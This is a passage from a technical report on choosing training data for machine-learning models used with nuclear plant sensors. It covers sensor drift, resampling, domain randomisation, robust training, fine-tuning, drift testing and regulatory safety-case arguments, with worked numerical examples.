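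They then set the accuracy needed in each condition. If the plant needs at least 90% at low power, the focused pump classifier from the earlier example fails on the first day, because it reaches only 80% there despite its better average. The limits may also differ by type of error. Adelard gives the example of a model that looks for structural defects in images. It might have to perform better on large defects than on small ones, and might be allowed more false alarms than missed defects.

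Finally, developers train the same type of model on each candidate data set and apply the expected drift to recordings they held back. They reject any candidate that breaks a limit at any point in the period, then choose the one with the lowest total error or expected harm. In *Smart Data Portfolios*, Yalta and Yalta (2026) propose a similar rule for data governance, in which an institution picks the best-performing mixture of data whose risk stays below a regulator's cap. Their measure of risk also includes unfairness and poor records of where the data came from.

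### A worked example with two sensors

Suppose a model estimates the temperature of a tank by taking a weighted average of readings from two sensors with independent errors. The precise sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1°C and the rough sensor's 0.3°C, so their variances are 0.01 and 0.09. The model's average squared error is lowest when each weight is proportional to 1/variance, which gives the precise sensor a weight of 0.9 and the rough one 0.1. Focused training data, recorded while both sensors were working properly, leads to these weights.

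For the broad data set, developers add a random offset with a variance of 0.08 to the precise sensor's reading in each example. The reading's error variance is then 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.09, the same as the rough sensor's, so the trained model gives the two sensors equal weight.

If the precise sensor later reads high by b in service, the average squared errors are

focused: 0.9² × 0.01 + 0.1² × 0.09 + (0.9b)² = 0.009 + 0.81b²

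broad: 0.5² × 0.01 + 0.5² × 0.09 + (0.5b)² = 0.025 + 0.25b².

At launch, the broad model's squared error is nearly three times the focused model's. The two errors are equal when b reaches 0.17°C, which takes about 1.7 years if b grows by 0.1°C a year. Because the focused model's error is smaller until then, its total squared error since launch stays lower until about 2.9 years.

A safety limit may matter more than either date. Random errors largely cancel out over many readings, but the offset leaves a systematic error of 0.9b in the focused model and 0.5b in the broad one. If the limit on systematic error is 0.25°C, the focused model can stay in service for 2.8 years and the broad one for 5 years.

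Both calculations assume that nobody recalibrates the sensor. If technicians reset the offset to zero at regular intervals, the results depend on the length of the interval:

| Recalibration interval | Average squared error, focused | Average squared error, broad | Largest systematic error, focused | Largest systematic error, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0117 | 0.0258 | 0.09°C | 0.05°C |
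| 2 years | 0.0198 | 0.0283 | 0.18°C | 0.10°C |
| 3 years | 0.0333 | 0.0325 | 0.27°C | 0.15°C |
| 5 years | 0.0765 | 0.0458 | 0.45°C | 0.25°C |

With recalibration every one or two years, the focused model is better however long it stays in service. With recalibration every three years, the focused and broad models have almost equal averages, but the focused model exceeds the limit. A plant that wants to recalibrate less often therefore also has to reconsider its training data.

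Developers can also choose the variance of the random offset they add. The best variance is the average of b² over the interval, which is 0.03 for three years. A model trained with this variance has weights of about 0.69 and 0.31, an average squared error of 0.0277 and a largest systematic error of 0.21°C, so it performs better than both original models at that interval. The original variance of 0.08 would be best for an interval of about 4.9 years.

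Sometimes it is best to stop using a sensor. The rough sensor alone has a squared error of 0.09, whatever happens to the precise one. If the precise sensor starts reading 1°C high, the squared error rises to 0.819 for the focused model and 0.275 for the broad model. Excluding the precise sensor gives a lower error than either model whenever its offset exceeds about 0.51°C. But excluding it by mistake when it is working properly would make the squared error ten times as large as the focused model's.

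Excluding faulty sensor data requires knowing which sensor is wrong. When two sensors disagree, at least one has a fault, but the disagreement alone doesn't identify which. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (2025) describes a system that divides sensors into a reliable and an unreliable set, then looks for faults by comparing predicted signals with actual readings.

Broad training also fails if both sensors drift together, perhaps because they share a power supply. If both read high by b, any weights that add up to one give a systematic error of b. The focused model is then always slightly better, and only an independent measurement would reveal the drift.

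### Real, third-party and simulated data

Adelard considers real data from the intended application the most convincing evidence that the training data is representative. Such data is often scarce, especially for plant faults and sensor failures, when the plant may rely on the model most. It also covers only conditions that have already occurred at the plant. Routine cleaning can narrow it further, since a script that deletes outliers may delete the sensor faults that the model needs to learn from.

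Third-party data sets are often larger and more varied, but their mix of conditions probably differs from the plant's, so Adelard suggests that developers may need to select a suitable part of the data. This is easier if the supplier documents the original sources. Records pooled from a company's own sites have similar advantages and are usually better documented, but they can bring the conflicts and shortcuts described earlier.

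Simulation can produce as many rare events as developers want, with labels that are correct within the simulation. But even the most detailed simulators make approximations, and small changes in training data can have unpredictable effects on a model. Adelard therefore thinks it will be hard to build confidence in a model trained only on simulated data, but that such data can be useful for filling known gaps.

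Robotics provides some evidence for combining real and simulated data. According to *Physical AI* (2026), Maddukuri and colleagues (2025) found that adding simulated data improved the real-world performance of a robot arm and a humanoid robot by 38% on average. The benefit remained when the real data set grew to 400 demonstrations. In another study, of robots pushing objects, training on both kinds of data together worked better than training on simulated data first and real data afterwards.

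### Matching the operating mix or over-representing hazards

The simplest option is to give each condition the same share of the training data as it has in operation. The test score is then easy to interpret, and the model's predicted fault probabilities will at least reflect the right fault rate. However, such data contains few faults, and somewhat over-representing a rare state can reduce even the average error, as the earlier low-power calculation showed.

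Developers can over-represent hazardous events by collecting more real examples of them, copying existing examples, creating artificial ones, or discarding some of the ordinary examples. A popular method called SMOTE creates an artificial example by picking a point between two similar real ones. Only new examples add information about how the events vary, so Adelard's leak detector would need different types of leak. A SMOTE example halfway between a leaking valve and a cracked pipe may not correspond to any real leak.

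All of these methods change the fault rate that the model learns. The vibration pattern in the earlier example, which appears in 90% of readings from faulty pumps and 5% from healthy ones, means a 15% chance of a fault when 1% of readings come from faulty pumps. A model trained on equal numbers of faulty and healthy readings would instead state

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05) ≈ 95%.

If the alarm sounds whenever the stated chance of a fault exceeds 50%, then in every 10,000 readings this model will catch 90 of the 100 faulty ones but also raise 495 false alarms. Operators who believe the 95% will be wrong about most alarms and may then start to ignore them.

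A model trained on the true mix would output 15% and raise no alarm at that threshold. With the threshold lowered to 10%, it would raise the same alarms as the other model and still output the correct probability. If missing a fault is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%.

Medical data suggests that moving the threshold often works better than balancing the training data. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) trained models on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients, both in their original form and balanced to have equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome. They balanced the training data by copying records, discarding records or generating synthetic ones with SMOTE, and left the test data unchanged. None of the three methods consistently improved the models' ability to rank patients by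 risk, and all tended to make the predicted probabilities less accurate. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) cites a similar result from 1,566 prediction models built on four health databases.

The earlier results for the Salem pumps, where balanced data improved recall, do not contradict this, because recall depends on the threshold and a lower threshold might have produced much of the same gain. However, the decision tree may have assigned every reading the same probability, and a lower threshold could not have fixed that.

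How much resampling distorts a model's stated probabilities depends on the method. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) measured the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies on five data sets. SMOTE, which adds synthetic rare examples, widened the gap by 0.009. Discarding ordinary examples widened it from 0.008 to 0.395 on a data set with 70 ordinary cases for each rare one, largely because too few examples remained to learn from.

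Developers who know the true fault rate can correct the probabilities with

corrected odds = stated odds × (odds of a fault in operation / odds of a fault in the training data).

The 95% above corresponds to odds of 18 to 1. Multiplying by 1/99 gives odds of 0.18 to 1, or 15%. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* found that this correction works after random discarding but not after SMOTE, which also changes what the rare cases look like. In its tests, refitting the probabilities to data with the true mix corrected them. But *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* reports simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025) in which refitting did not always work.

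### Simulated sensor faults and domain randomisation

To simulate a sensor fault, developers copy a real recording, alter one sensor's readings and keep the original label. They can add an offset, a slow ramp, noise or a delay, or freeze the reading at its last value. This takes little effort and covers faults that the plant has not yet had. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) provides a benchmark that tests how well virtual sensors in several fields withstand sensor failures.

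Calibration records give a sensible range for the offsets. As the two-sensor example showed, too small a range leaves the model dependent on a drifting sensor, and too large a range makes it rely too little on a good one. The altered recordings must also be physically consistent. If a temperature sensor also controls a valve, a higher reading in the real plant would move the valve and change several other readings. A recording in which developers raise only the temperature reading will not include those changes.

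Robotics engineers use a wider version of this method, called domain randomisation. They train a controller in simulation while randomly varying properties such as mass, friction, motor strength and sensor delay. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) cautions that the real machine's properties may fall outside the chosen ranges. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), wide ranges can also make a controller overcautious on a normal machine. For example, a controller trained for both good and poor grip may brake early even when grip is good.

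One test with a humanoid robot shows that the ranges can be too narrow or too wide. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of ranges by how closely the robot followed a commanded forward speed. The typical error was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with intermediate ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones. Sideways speed and turning were about equally accurate with all three, so the best ranges may depend on which output matters most.

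Randomisation doesn't always make much difference. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) found that controllers trained with and without it performed about equally well in simulation. Varying how strongly the motors responded had no clear benefit and did not improve real-world success.

The same project shows how independent random choices can produce unrealistic combinations. Static friction, which resists the start of sliding, must be at least as large as sliding friction. The standard software chose the two values independently and lowered the sliding value whenever it exceeded the static one, so the two values were equal on many simulated surfaces. The researchers instead chose the sliding value first and then a static value no smaller than it. Developers of a plant model could similarly draw one common offset for sensors that share a cause of drift, plus a small separate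 offset for each sensor.

Engineers can limit the drawbacks of wide ranges by first measuring the important properties of the real machine, then randomising only what remains uncertain. They can also widen each range in steps, each time the controller performs well enough within the current one. For vibration control in vehicles, *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the learned controller with a conventional model-based method, which is meant to make learning easier and the controller less cautious when ranges are wide.

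### Training for the worst case

A model can have good average accuracy and still do very poorly on a small group. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tested five standard methods on five collections of tabular data. Their mean accuracy was 72% to 74% overall, but only 45% to 48% for the group with the worst results.

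Worst-group training measures the loss in each group separately and gives more weight to the group with the highest loss. For the pump classifiers, this would favour the broad model, whose worst accuracy is 92%, over the focused model, whose worst is 80%. It would do so even if the station almost never ran at low power. The method suits a plant where a rare condition is as dangerous as a common one.

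Worst-group training needs groups that reflect the real hazards, and it can fail when one group is impossible to predict well. Suppose 15% of the low-power labels are random mistakes. No model could then reliably score above 85% on those readings, but training would keep giving them more weight and could reduce accuracy at full power without improving it at low power. Developers should therefore check the worst group's labels before using this method.

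Distributionally robust optimisation does not need named groups. It considers every distribution of data within a chosen distance, called the radius, of the training data, and minimises the loss on the worst of them. The error limit that Li and colleagues derived for the shifted data has the form

L × (distance from the shifted data to the nearest distribution within the radius) + a penalty that grows with the radius + a remainder that does not depend on the radius,

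where L is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the data. A larger radius reduces the distance but increases the penalty. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) found this pattern in models that score the answers of AI chatbots. Their performance improved as the radius grew to 0.2 and declined beyond that.

This protection can increase the average error. In the two-sensor example, suppose developers prepare for the worst offset in a three-year interval, 0.3°C, instead of the average. The best weights become 0.47 and 0.53. Compared with the weights of 0.69 and 0.31, these reduce the squared error at the end of the interval from 0.056 to 0.047 but raise the three-year average from 0.028 to 0.034. The change is worthwhile only if an error at the end of the interval would be much more harmful than the same error earlier.

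Li and colleagues also studied robust satisficing. Developers set an acceptable level of loss, and the program then looks for a model whose loss rises as slowly as possible above that level as the data moves away from the training distribution. They found that distributionally robust optimisation works better when developers know the size of a shift but not its direction, while robust satisficing can work better when developers know the direction but seriously underestimate the size. A transmitter that may drift either way within a known tolerance resembles the first case, and a pipe that fouls at an unknown rate resembles the second. They tested both methods on stock and ordering decisions, so the comparison with plant sensors is only an analogy.

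### Broad pretraining, fine-tuning and weight averaging

Developers can also start with a model that someone else has pretrained on very broad data and adapt it to their plant. In full fine-tuning, they continue training all the model's parameters on their own focused data. In linear probing, they freeze the layers that compute features from the inputs, as with the frozen encoders described earlier, and train only the final layer.

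*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning with linear probing on ten image tasks. Fine-tuning was more accurate on images like those used for adaptation (85% against 83%) but less accurate on images that differed from them (59% against 66%).

A small example shows how fine-tuning can damage a good pretrained model. Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained model computes the feature x₁ + x₂ and multiplies it by 1, so it correctly gives the inputs equal weight, but its answers are half the correct size. At the new plant, x₁ varies but x₂ is always zero. Linear probing changes the multiplier to 2, which gives the right answer for every input.

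Full fine-tuning changes both the multiplier and the feature's coefficient for x₁. With very small steps, both end at √2, or about 1.41, because their product must be 2. The coefficient for x₂ stays at 1 because x₂ doesn't vary in the new plant's data. The final model, 2x₁ + 1.41x₂, fits that data perfectly but underestimates the effect of x₂ by 29% once x₂ begins to vary.

Kumar and colleagues reduced this damage by linear probing first and fully fine-tuning afterwards. In the example, the multiplier is already 2 when fine-tuning begins, so fine-tuning changes nothing. On the image tasks, this method was on average one percentage point more accurate than fine-tuning alone on familiar images and ten points more accurate on shifted ones. Linear probing's advantage over fine-tuning depends on good pretrained features and a large shift. Where the features were weaker or the new images closely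 resembled the old ones, fine-tuning sometimes did better than linear probing.

Weight averaging is another way to keep some of the pretrained model's breadth. After fine-tuning, developers set each parameter to

(1 − α) × pretrained value + α × fine-tuned value,

where α is between 0 and 1. This requires no further training and does not slow the model down. Wortsman and colleagues introduced the method in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021). Compared with earlier methods, it raised accuracy on shifted images by four to six percentage points without reducing accuracy on the main task.

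In the two-sensor example, averaging the focused weights (0.9 and 0.1) with the broad ones (0.5 and 0.5) gives 0.7 and 0.3, which are almost the best weights for a three-year interval. The example is unusually simple because averaging the weights of two linear models also averages their answers. Large neural networks do not have this property, so weight averaging relies on the two models being similar enough that mixtures of their weights also work well.

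Later results are mixed. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model to recognise bird species. Halfway averaging raised one score on a separate bird data set from 71.6 to 82.3 and slightly raised the score on the target species. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025), averaging helped on a task that the pretrained model already did well, but not on wildlife photographs, where the pretrained model did poorly. In *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026), a speech-recognition model's error on the main test rose steadily as researchers moved its parameters back towards the pretrained ones.

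A pretrained model that performs poorly at the plant's task therefore adds little to an average. Developers also need data from shifted conditions to choose α, because a test under the plant's usual conditions will tend to favour the fine-tuned model.

*RoFt-Mol* (2025) discusses a related method that penalises parameters during fine-tuning for moving away from their pretrained values. In effect, it averages each parameter's pretrained and fine-tuned values, in proportions that vary between parameters. This allows larger changes where the new data strongly supports them, but developers must retrain the model each time they adjust the penalty.

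Most of this evidence comes from images, and a suitable pretrained model may not exist for a particular set of plant sensors. Adelard points out that even when one exists, the supplier may not disclose its code or training data, and the model could contain accidental or malicious backdoors that cause errors in specific circumstances. Adelard thinks the gain in performance may still justify using a pretrained model in many applications, particularly those with lower hazards, if developers can show that its original training data is relevant.

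### Several specialised models with a selector

Developers can train a separate model for each condition and use a selector to choose between them, which avoids relying on one model that compromises across all conditions. The reactor leak models mentioned earlier could work this way. Each model has a narrower task, and engineers can retrain one without changing the others.

The whole system then depends on the selector. Suppose one specialist is right 99% of the time at full power, another is right 95% of the time at low power, and either is right only 60% of the time in the other's condition. If the selector chooses correctly 98% of the time, the system's accuracy is

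full power: 0.98 × 99% + 0.02 × 60% = 98.2%

low power: 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 60% = 94.3%.

Both figures are better than the single broad model's 97% and 92%. But if the selector is right only 90% of the time, they fall to 95.1% and 91.5%, and the broad model is better in both conditions. The selector must choose correctly about 95% of the time to match the broad model at full power.

Identifying the current condition is easy when one reliable measurement, such as reactor power, defines it. Deciding whether a sensor has begun to drift or a camera image is too dark is much harder. Adelard notes that automatic checks for such conditions may be infeasible with current technology, and that a learned check has many of the same weaknesses as the model it supports. Choosing the specialist model with the highest confidence score is also unsafe, because Adelard finds little evidence that these scores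 match the probability that a model is right.

Specialist models can also give different outputs near the boundary between their conditions. If the selector switches at 60% power and the reactor runs close to that level, the output may jump back and forth. Engineers can prevent this by switching to the full-power model only above 65% and back only below 55%, but both models then need training data from the range in between. For conditions that the selector can't identify, developers may need a broad model as a fallback, with its own training data and tests.

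## Testing the model and justifying it before deployment

When developers choose between a focused and a broad version of the same model, the usual random split of one data set into training and held-back readings cannot show how sensitive either is to drift, because both parts have the same mix of dates, operating conditions and sensor errors.

The tank-temperature model from the previous section illustrates the problem. Its focused version gives the precise sensor a weight of 0.9 and the rough sensor a weight of 0.1, while its broad version weights them equally. The table gives each version's average squared error on readings held back from each data set.

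| Source of the held-back readings | Focused version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| Focused data | 0.009 | 0.025 |
| Broad data, with random offsets added | 0.074 | 0.045 |

Each version wins on a random sample of its own training data. The split only repeats the developers' assumption about future offsets.

Shuffling also makes the test too easy when readings come from a continuous record. If a plant records one reading a minute and developers train on a random 80% of them, each held-back reading has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training data. Little changes in a minute, so a model could score well by memorising the neighbours.

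### Holding out periods, sites and operating modes

Developers can simulate real drift more closely by holding back a whole block of data. With records from 2018 to 2025, they could build a drift matrix like the one Holzinger and Colletti used, starting with a model trained on data through 2019.

Such records provide few long-range tests. In the earlier planning example, a model had to last four years beyond its newest training data. If every training set must cover at least two years, eight years of records allow only three tests of the fourth year, with cut-offs at the end of 2019, 2020 and 2021. All three tests come from the same plant, and none includes a change that has not yet happened there.

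After these tests, developers will usually want to retrain on all eight years of data. But retraining can change a model unpredictably, so the results from the held-out years are then evidence about the training method and only indirect evidence about the deployed model. The final model needs further tests that do not depend on future data.

Holding out a whole site from training shows how the model performs with unfamiliar instruments and operating habits. To see what happens if the plant enters a mode the model wasn't trained on, developers can hold out an operating mode, such as low power. A focused model may fail this second test and still be usable, provided that its operating domain excludes that mode and something in the plant enforces the exclusion.

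### Injecting drift until the model breaks a limit

Another approach is to test the model on accurate recordings that it has not seen. Developers add a small offset to one input, measure the error in the output, and increase the offset in steps until the error exceeds a limit. They can then compare that offset with the drift they expect before the next recalibration.

For the tank model, with a limit of 0.25°C on systematic error, the break points are:

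| Injected fault | Focused version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| Precise sensor reads high | 0.28°C | 0.50°C |
| Rough sensor reads high | 2.50°C | 0.50°C |
| Both read high by the same amount | 0.25°C | 0.25°C |

The broad version tolerates more drift in the precise sensor but much less in the rough one, because it relies on the rough sensor five times as heavily. It has no advantage when both sensors drift together. Testing drift only in the precise sensor would therefore lead developers to overstate the case for broad data. Developers should also test offsets in both directions, and joint offsets in sensors that share a power supply, a room or a reference instrument.

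The break point should exceed a pessimistic estimate of drift, not the average. In the pressure-switch example, the tolerance interval over 30 months reached +0.56% of span, so a model that breaks its limit at 0.7% would have some margin over that period, while one that breaks it at 0.5% would have none.

The tank model's error grows steadily with the offset, so it fails at every offset beyond the break point and at none below it. A neural network might pass at 0.2% and 0.4% of span but fail at 0.3%. Testers of conventional software concentrate on boundary values because they can predict how the software behaves between them. Adelard warns that this approach may not work for AI, since researchers have found defects far from the expected edge cases. Developers therefore need to increase the offset in small steps and should continue testing past the first failure.

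### Reweighting results to another operating mix

As the pump example showed, a model's accuracy in each condition determines its overall accuracy for any mix of conditions. Developers can therefore calculate the mix at which the model's overall accuracy would fall below a required level. If the pump classifier must be right at least 95% of the time overall, the focused version, which is 99% accurate at full power and 80% at low power, meets the requirement until low power exceeds 21% of readings. The broad version, which is 97% accurate at full power and 92% at low power, meets it until low power exceeds 40%.

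Reweighting needs no new data, but it can make a result much less certain. Suppose the test set contains 950 full-power and 50 low-power readings. The focused version's accuracy is 98.05%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. When the results are reweighted to 30% low power, its accuracy is 93.3% and the margin grows to about 3.4 points, because nearly all the uncertainty now comes from the 50 low-power readings.

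Reweighting cannot reveal a changed relation, and it gives no answer for a condition that the test set lacks.

### How many tests a failure rate requires

An operator may also want to state how often the model fails. If it fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

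(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

Showing that a model fails less than once in 1,000 inputs takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Allowing one failure raises the number of tests to about 4,740, and allowing two raises it to about 6,300.

A good model can easily miss this target. One that fails once in 3,000 inputs fails a third as often as the requirement allows, but has only a 37% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. For a 90% chance of passing, it could fail only about once in 28,500 inputs.

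The tests also have to be independent. A run of 3,000 one-minute readings covers only 50 hours, and if the plant was steady during that time, the readings may count as little more than a handful of independent tests. At one independent test a day, collecting 3,000 would take more than eight years. There are even fewer whole sites to test on. If a model passes at six held-out plants, the exact 95% upper bound on the share of similar plants where it would fail is 39%.

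The number of tests grows quickly when each condition needs its own bound. The five factors in the driving study had 2, 4, 3, 2 and 2 levels, which makes 96 conditions and about 288,000 tests. Adelard expects that in most applications a person will have to define the right output for each test or review the result. At one minute per test, that is 4,800 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Each bound also has a 5% risk of being wrong. For 95% confidence in all 96 bounds together, each condition needs about 7,560 tests, which brings the total to roughly 726,000.

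Developers can run fewer tests in total by pooling conditions. If they draw 3,000 tests from the expected operating mix and see no failures, they can bound the average failure rate at 1 in 1,000. But a condition that makes up 1% of that mix receives only 30 tests, so its failure rate could be about 10%. If drift raised its share to 20%, the overall failure rate could reach 2%. Pooling is safer when there is a physical reason to expect the same failure rate in each condition and some test results from each condition support that expectation.

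They can also set stricter bounds where a failure is more dangerous. Suppose that failures would be hazardous in six of the 96 conditions, costly in 30 and merely inconvenient in the other 60:

| Conditions | Upper bound on failure rate | Tests for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hazardous | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 18,000 |
| 30 costly | 1 in 100 | 300 | 9,000 |
| 60 inconvenient | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1,800 |

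This takes 28,800 tests, a tenth of the original number. The division should be based on the hazard analysis, because a condition that looks harmless to a data scientist may leave the operators little time to react.

A third option is to test only enough conditions to include every pair of factor levels, such as summer with night. For the driving factors, twelve well-chosen conditions are enough, which means 36,000 tests at 3,000 per condition. This approach could miss a failure that occurs only when three particular levels coincide.

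CNSC, ONR and NRC state that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system, and that testing alone cannot provide significant assurance for most AI systems. The 3/n bound does not solve this problem, because it applies only while each kind of input occurs as often as it did in the tests.

### Choosing between versions of a model

Developers often train many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on familiar data. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a case where this would have selected the version that did worst on less familiar data. Their model checks Polish text for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They trained the original and two variants, each with a single change, on the same data. They tested all three on text similar to the training data, which was mostly statements, and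 on prompts written in a less familiar style, as instructions to produce something harmful.

The scores below are macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five categories, where 1 is perfect. A model's F1 for a category is high only if it flags most of the texts in that category and most of its flags are right.

| Version | Familiar text | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9111 | 0.699 |
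| Extra weight on rare categories | 0.9136 | 0.656 |
| Averages the network's output over the whole text | 0.9138 | 0.606 |

The three versions rank in the opposite order on unfamiliar prompts from their order on familiar text. This is weak evidence because three versions would reverse order by chance one time in six, and their scores on familiar text differ by less than 0.003. Of the 520 unfamiliar prompts, 505 involved crime and only four involved vulgarity. The original scored 0.699, with a 95% interval of 0.493 to 0.797 that includes the scores of both other versions. The researchers had also chosen the original's settings partly by its results on these prompts. On four other public test sets, the original clearly beat the version with extra weights on two, lost to it on one and roughly tied on the other.

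The ten image tasks described earlier provide better evidence. Full fine-tuning beat linear probing on familiar images but did worse on shifted ones, while the yearbook portraits showed the opposite pattern. Developers can therefore use a familiar-data score to reject a plainly inadequate model, but they should choose among the rest by their results under drift.

Choosing the version with the best stress-test score makes that score too optimistic. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of three points, the highest score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. Developers therefore need to run a final test of the chosen version on data that nobody has used to make any choice.

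They also have to tune every candidate the same way. The Polish model scored 0.699 to a rival's 0.619 when only its own alarm thresholds had been adjusted on a sample of the prompts. When Górski and colleagues adjusted both models' thresholds, the rival scored 0.782 and their model 0.712, a difference that chance could explain.

More seriously, the adjusted thresholds flagged all safe text as crime. Nearly every prompt involved crime, so these thresholds gave the best score. Adjusting them on data that included safe text cut false flags to 5.5%, but the model's score on the full set of unfamiliar prompts fell from 0.700 to 0.496. A plant could make the same mistake with a stress test that consists almost entirely of faults. The test should also include readings from healthy equipment under drifted conditions, to measure false alarms.

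### What the safety case must show about the data

The test results become evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Adelard expects the justification of the data to be a core part of that argument and proposes three principles.

Relevance means that the data suits the intended application. This is easier to show for focused data from the plant itself, since the developers of a broad set have to justify each outside source. Integrity means that the data is trustworthy, with correct labels, no missing features and protection against tampering. This is also usually harder to show for broad data, because each new site has its own labelling habits and calibration history.

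The third principle, sufficiency and completeness, requires enough data to train and test the model across its whole intended operating domain. Focused data is weakest on this principle. Adelard wants the data to cover accident conditions and failures of other components, and its distribution to reflect sensor noise and drift. Developers can narrow the operating domain so that a focused set covers more of it, but sensors still drift in a narrow domain. Adelard accepts that no data set will be perfect and calls for more research on how to apply the principles to AI.

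British operators must also keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Broadly, they have to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If training on two more years of records would halve the errors caused by a drifting sensor, a developer needs a good reason to leave those records out. One such reason could be that the extra records would make the model less accurate at launch, which also carries risk.

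The operator also has to show that using AI is preferable to using conventional equipment, even when a conventional limiter can make every possible output of the model safe. Adelard points out that the outputs would be just as safe if a random number generator replaced the model.

An ALARP argument normally starts from established good practice, but little exists for AI. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* quotes the regulators as finding only "limited established relevant good practice" after a first trial of AI safety cases. ONR (2026) has since completed a seven-month project on assurance for AI in computer vision and data classification.

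The UK nuclear industry expects computer-based systems to have both evidence of good development practice and an independent assessment of the finished system. Adelard notes that independent assessors can often do little with a trained model except test it as a black box. They could still run their own drift tests, with offsets and held-out periods that the developers did not choose.

### Three claims about failure

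Adelard expects AI components to fail sometimes and sets out three claims an operator can make about the consequences. A safety case may use different claims for different hazards.

The operator may claim that the wider system tolerates the failure. For example, a model might adjust a setting within a range where every value is safe. Drift would then make the model less useful without making the plant dangerous. But harm can be indirect. CNSC, ONR and NRC describe a model that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. If the turbine then has more unexpected shutdowns, so does the reactor, which puts unnecessary demand on the reactor's protection systems.

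Alternatively, the operator may claim that another safeguard, such as a person or a monitor, catches the failure before it causes harm. The focused pump classifier was wrong on 1.95% of readings at launch and 6.7% after the plant began to follow grid demand. A check that catches 95% of these errors would miss errors on about 0.1% of readings at launch and 0.34% after the change. If the check also relied on a drifting sensor and its catch rate fell to 70%, it would miss errors on about 2% of readings, 20 times the share at launch. The operator therefore needs to test the model and the check together under the same drift.

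The remaining claim is that the AI's risk is justified because it prevents a greater one. CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of AI that replaces workers at a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling dangerous material. The risk that the AI damages the cabinet may be negligible compared with the radiation dose that workers avoid. This comparison has to hold until the next version enters service, since drift can increase the risk without increasing the benefit.

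### An argument for each version of the tank model

If technicians can recalibrate the tank's precise sensor every two years, the focused version might be justified as follows. The sensor drifts by about 0.1°C a year, so its offset stays within 0.2°C, and the model stays within its limit for offsets up to 0.28°C. Averaged over the two years, the focused version's squared error is 0.0198 and the broad version's is 0.0283, so broad training data would make the estimates worse. The control system ignores the model when inputs fall outside the range of its training data.

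The weakest point is the dependence on maintenance. If technicians miss a recalibration, the model will exceed its limit about nine months later. Even if they recalibrate on time, the model will exceed the limit before the next recalibration if the sensor drifts faster than about 0.14°C a year.

Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes a project run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, in which regulators, operators and technologists worked through a mock safety case for AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data. They suggested verifying the data independently and tightly restricting the AI to the conditions it was trained on. Those restrictions would not catch a slowly growing offset in the readings, however, because the readings could stay within the permitted range.

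The broad version is easier to defend if technicians can reach the sensors only every four years. The precise sensor's offset would be about 0.4°C by then, which gives a systematic error of 0.20°C in the broad version and 0.36°C in the focused one. The broad version also has a lower average squared error over the four years, at 0.038 compared with 0.052. Calibration records from similar sensors support the range of offsets that the developers added to the training data. The broad version is less accurate at launch, but it is the only one that stays within the limit until the next recalibration.

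This argument depends on the two sensors drifting independently. If a shared fault makes both read high by an extra 0.1°C each year, on top of the precise sensor's own drift, the broad version's systematic error grows by 0.15°C a year and exceeds its limit after 20 months, 28 months before the technicians return. Thousands of tests that offset one sensor at a time would not reveal this. The operator would need an independent temperature measurement, or evidence that the sensors share no likely cause of drift.

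### What standards ask about data coverage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), first published by the University of York in 2021, is voluntary guidance rather than a formal standard. Under AMLAS, developers are expected to set and justify requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of their data. The guidance also calls for verification data that the model's developers have not seen. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy contributed to ONR's recent sandbox project.

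ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI safety in road vehicles. It sets out a life cycle for data sets, from requirements and safety analysis to maintenance, so developers have to consider whether the data remains suitable after launch. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full international standard.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for AI in aviation. In a 2026 paper, EASA asks for evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, including robustness testing, performance monitoring and controls on how developers collect, select and label data and ensure that it is representative. The proposal responds to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. EASA published it as a notice for comment, so developers should check which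 text is in force before citing it. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second notice, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

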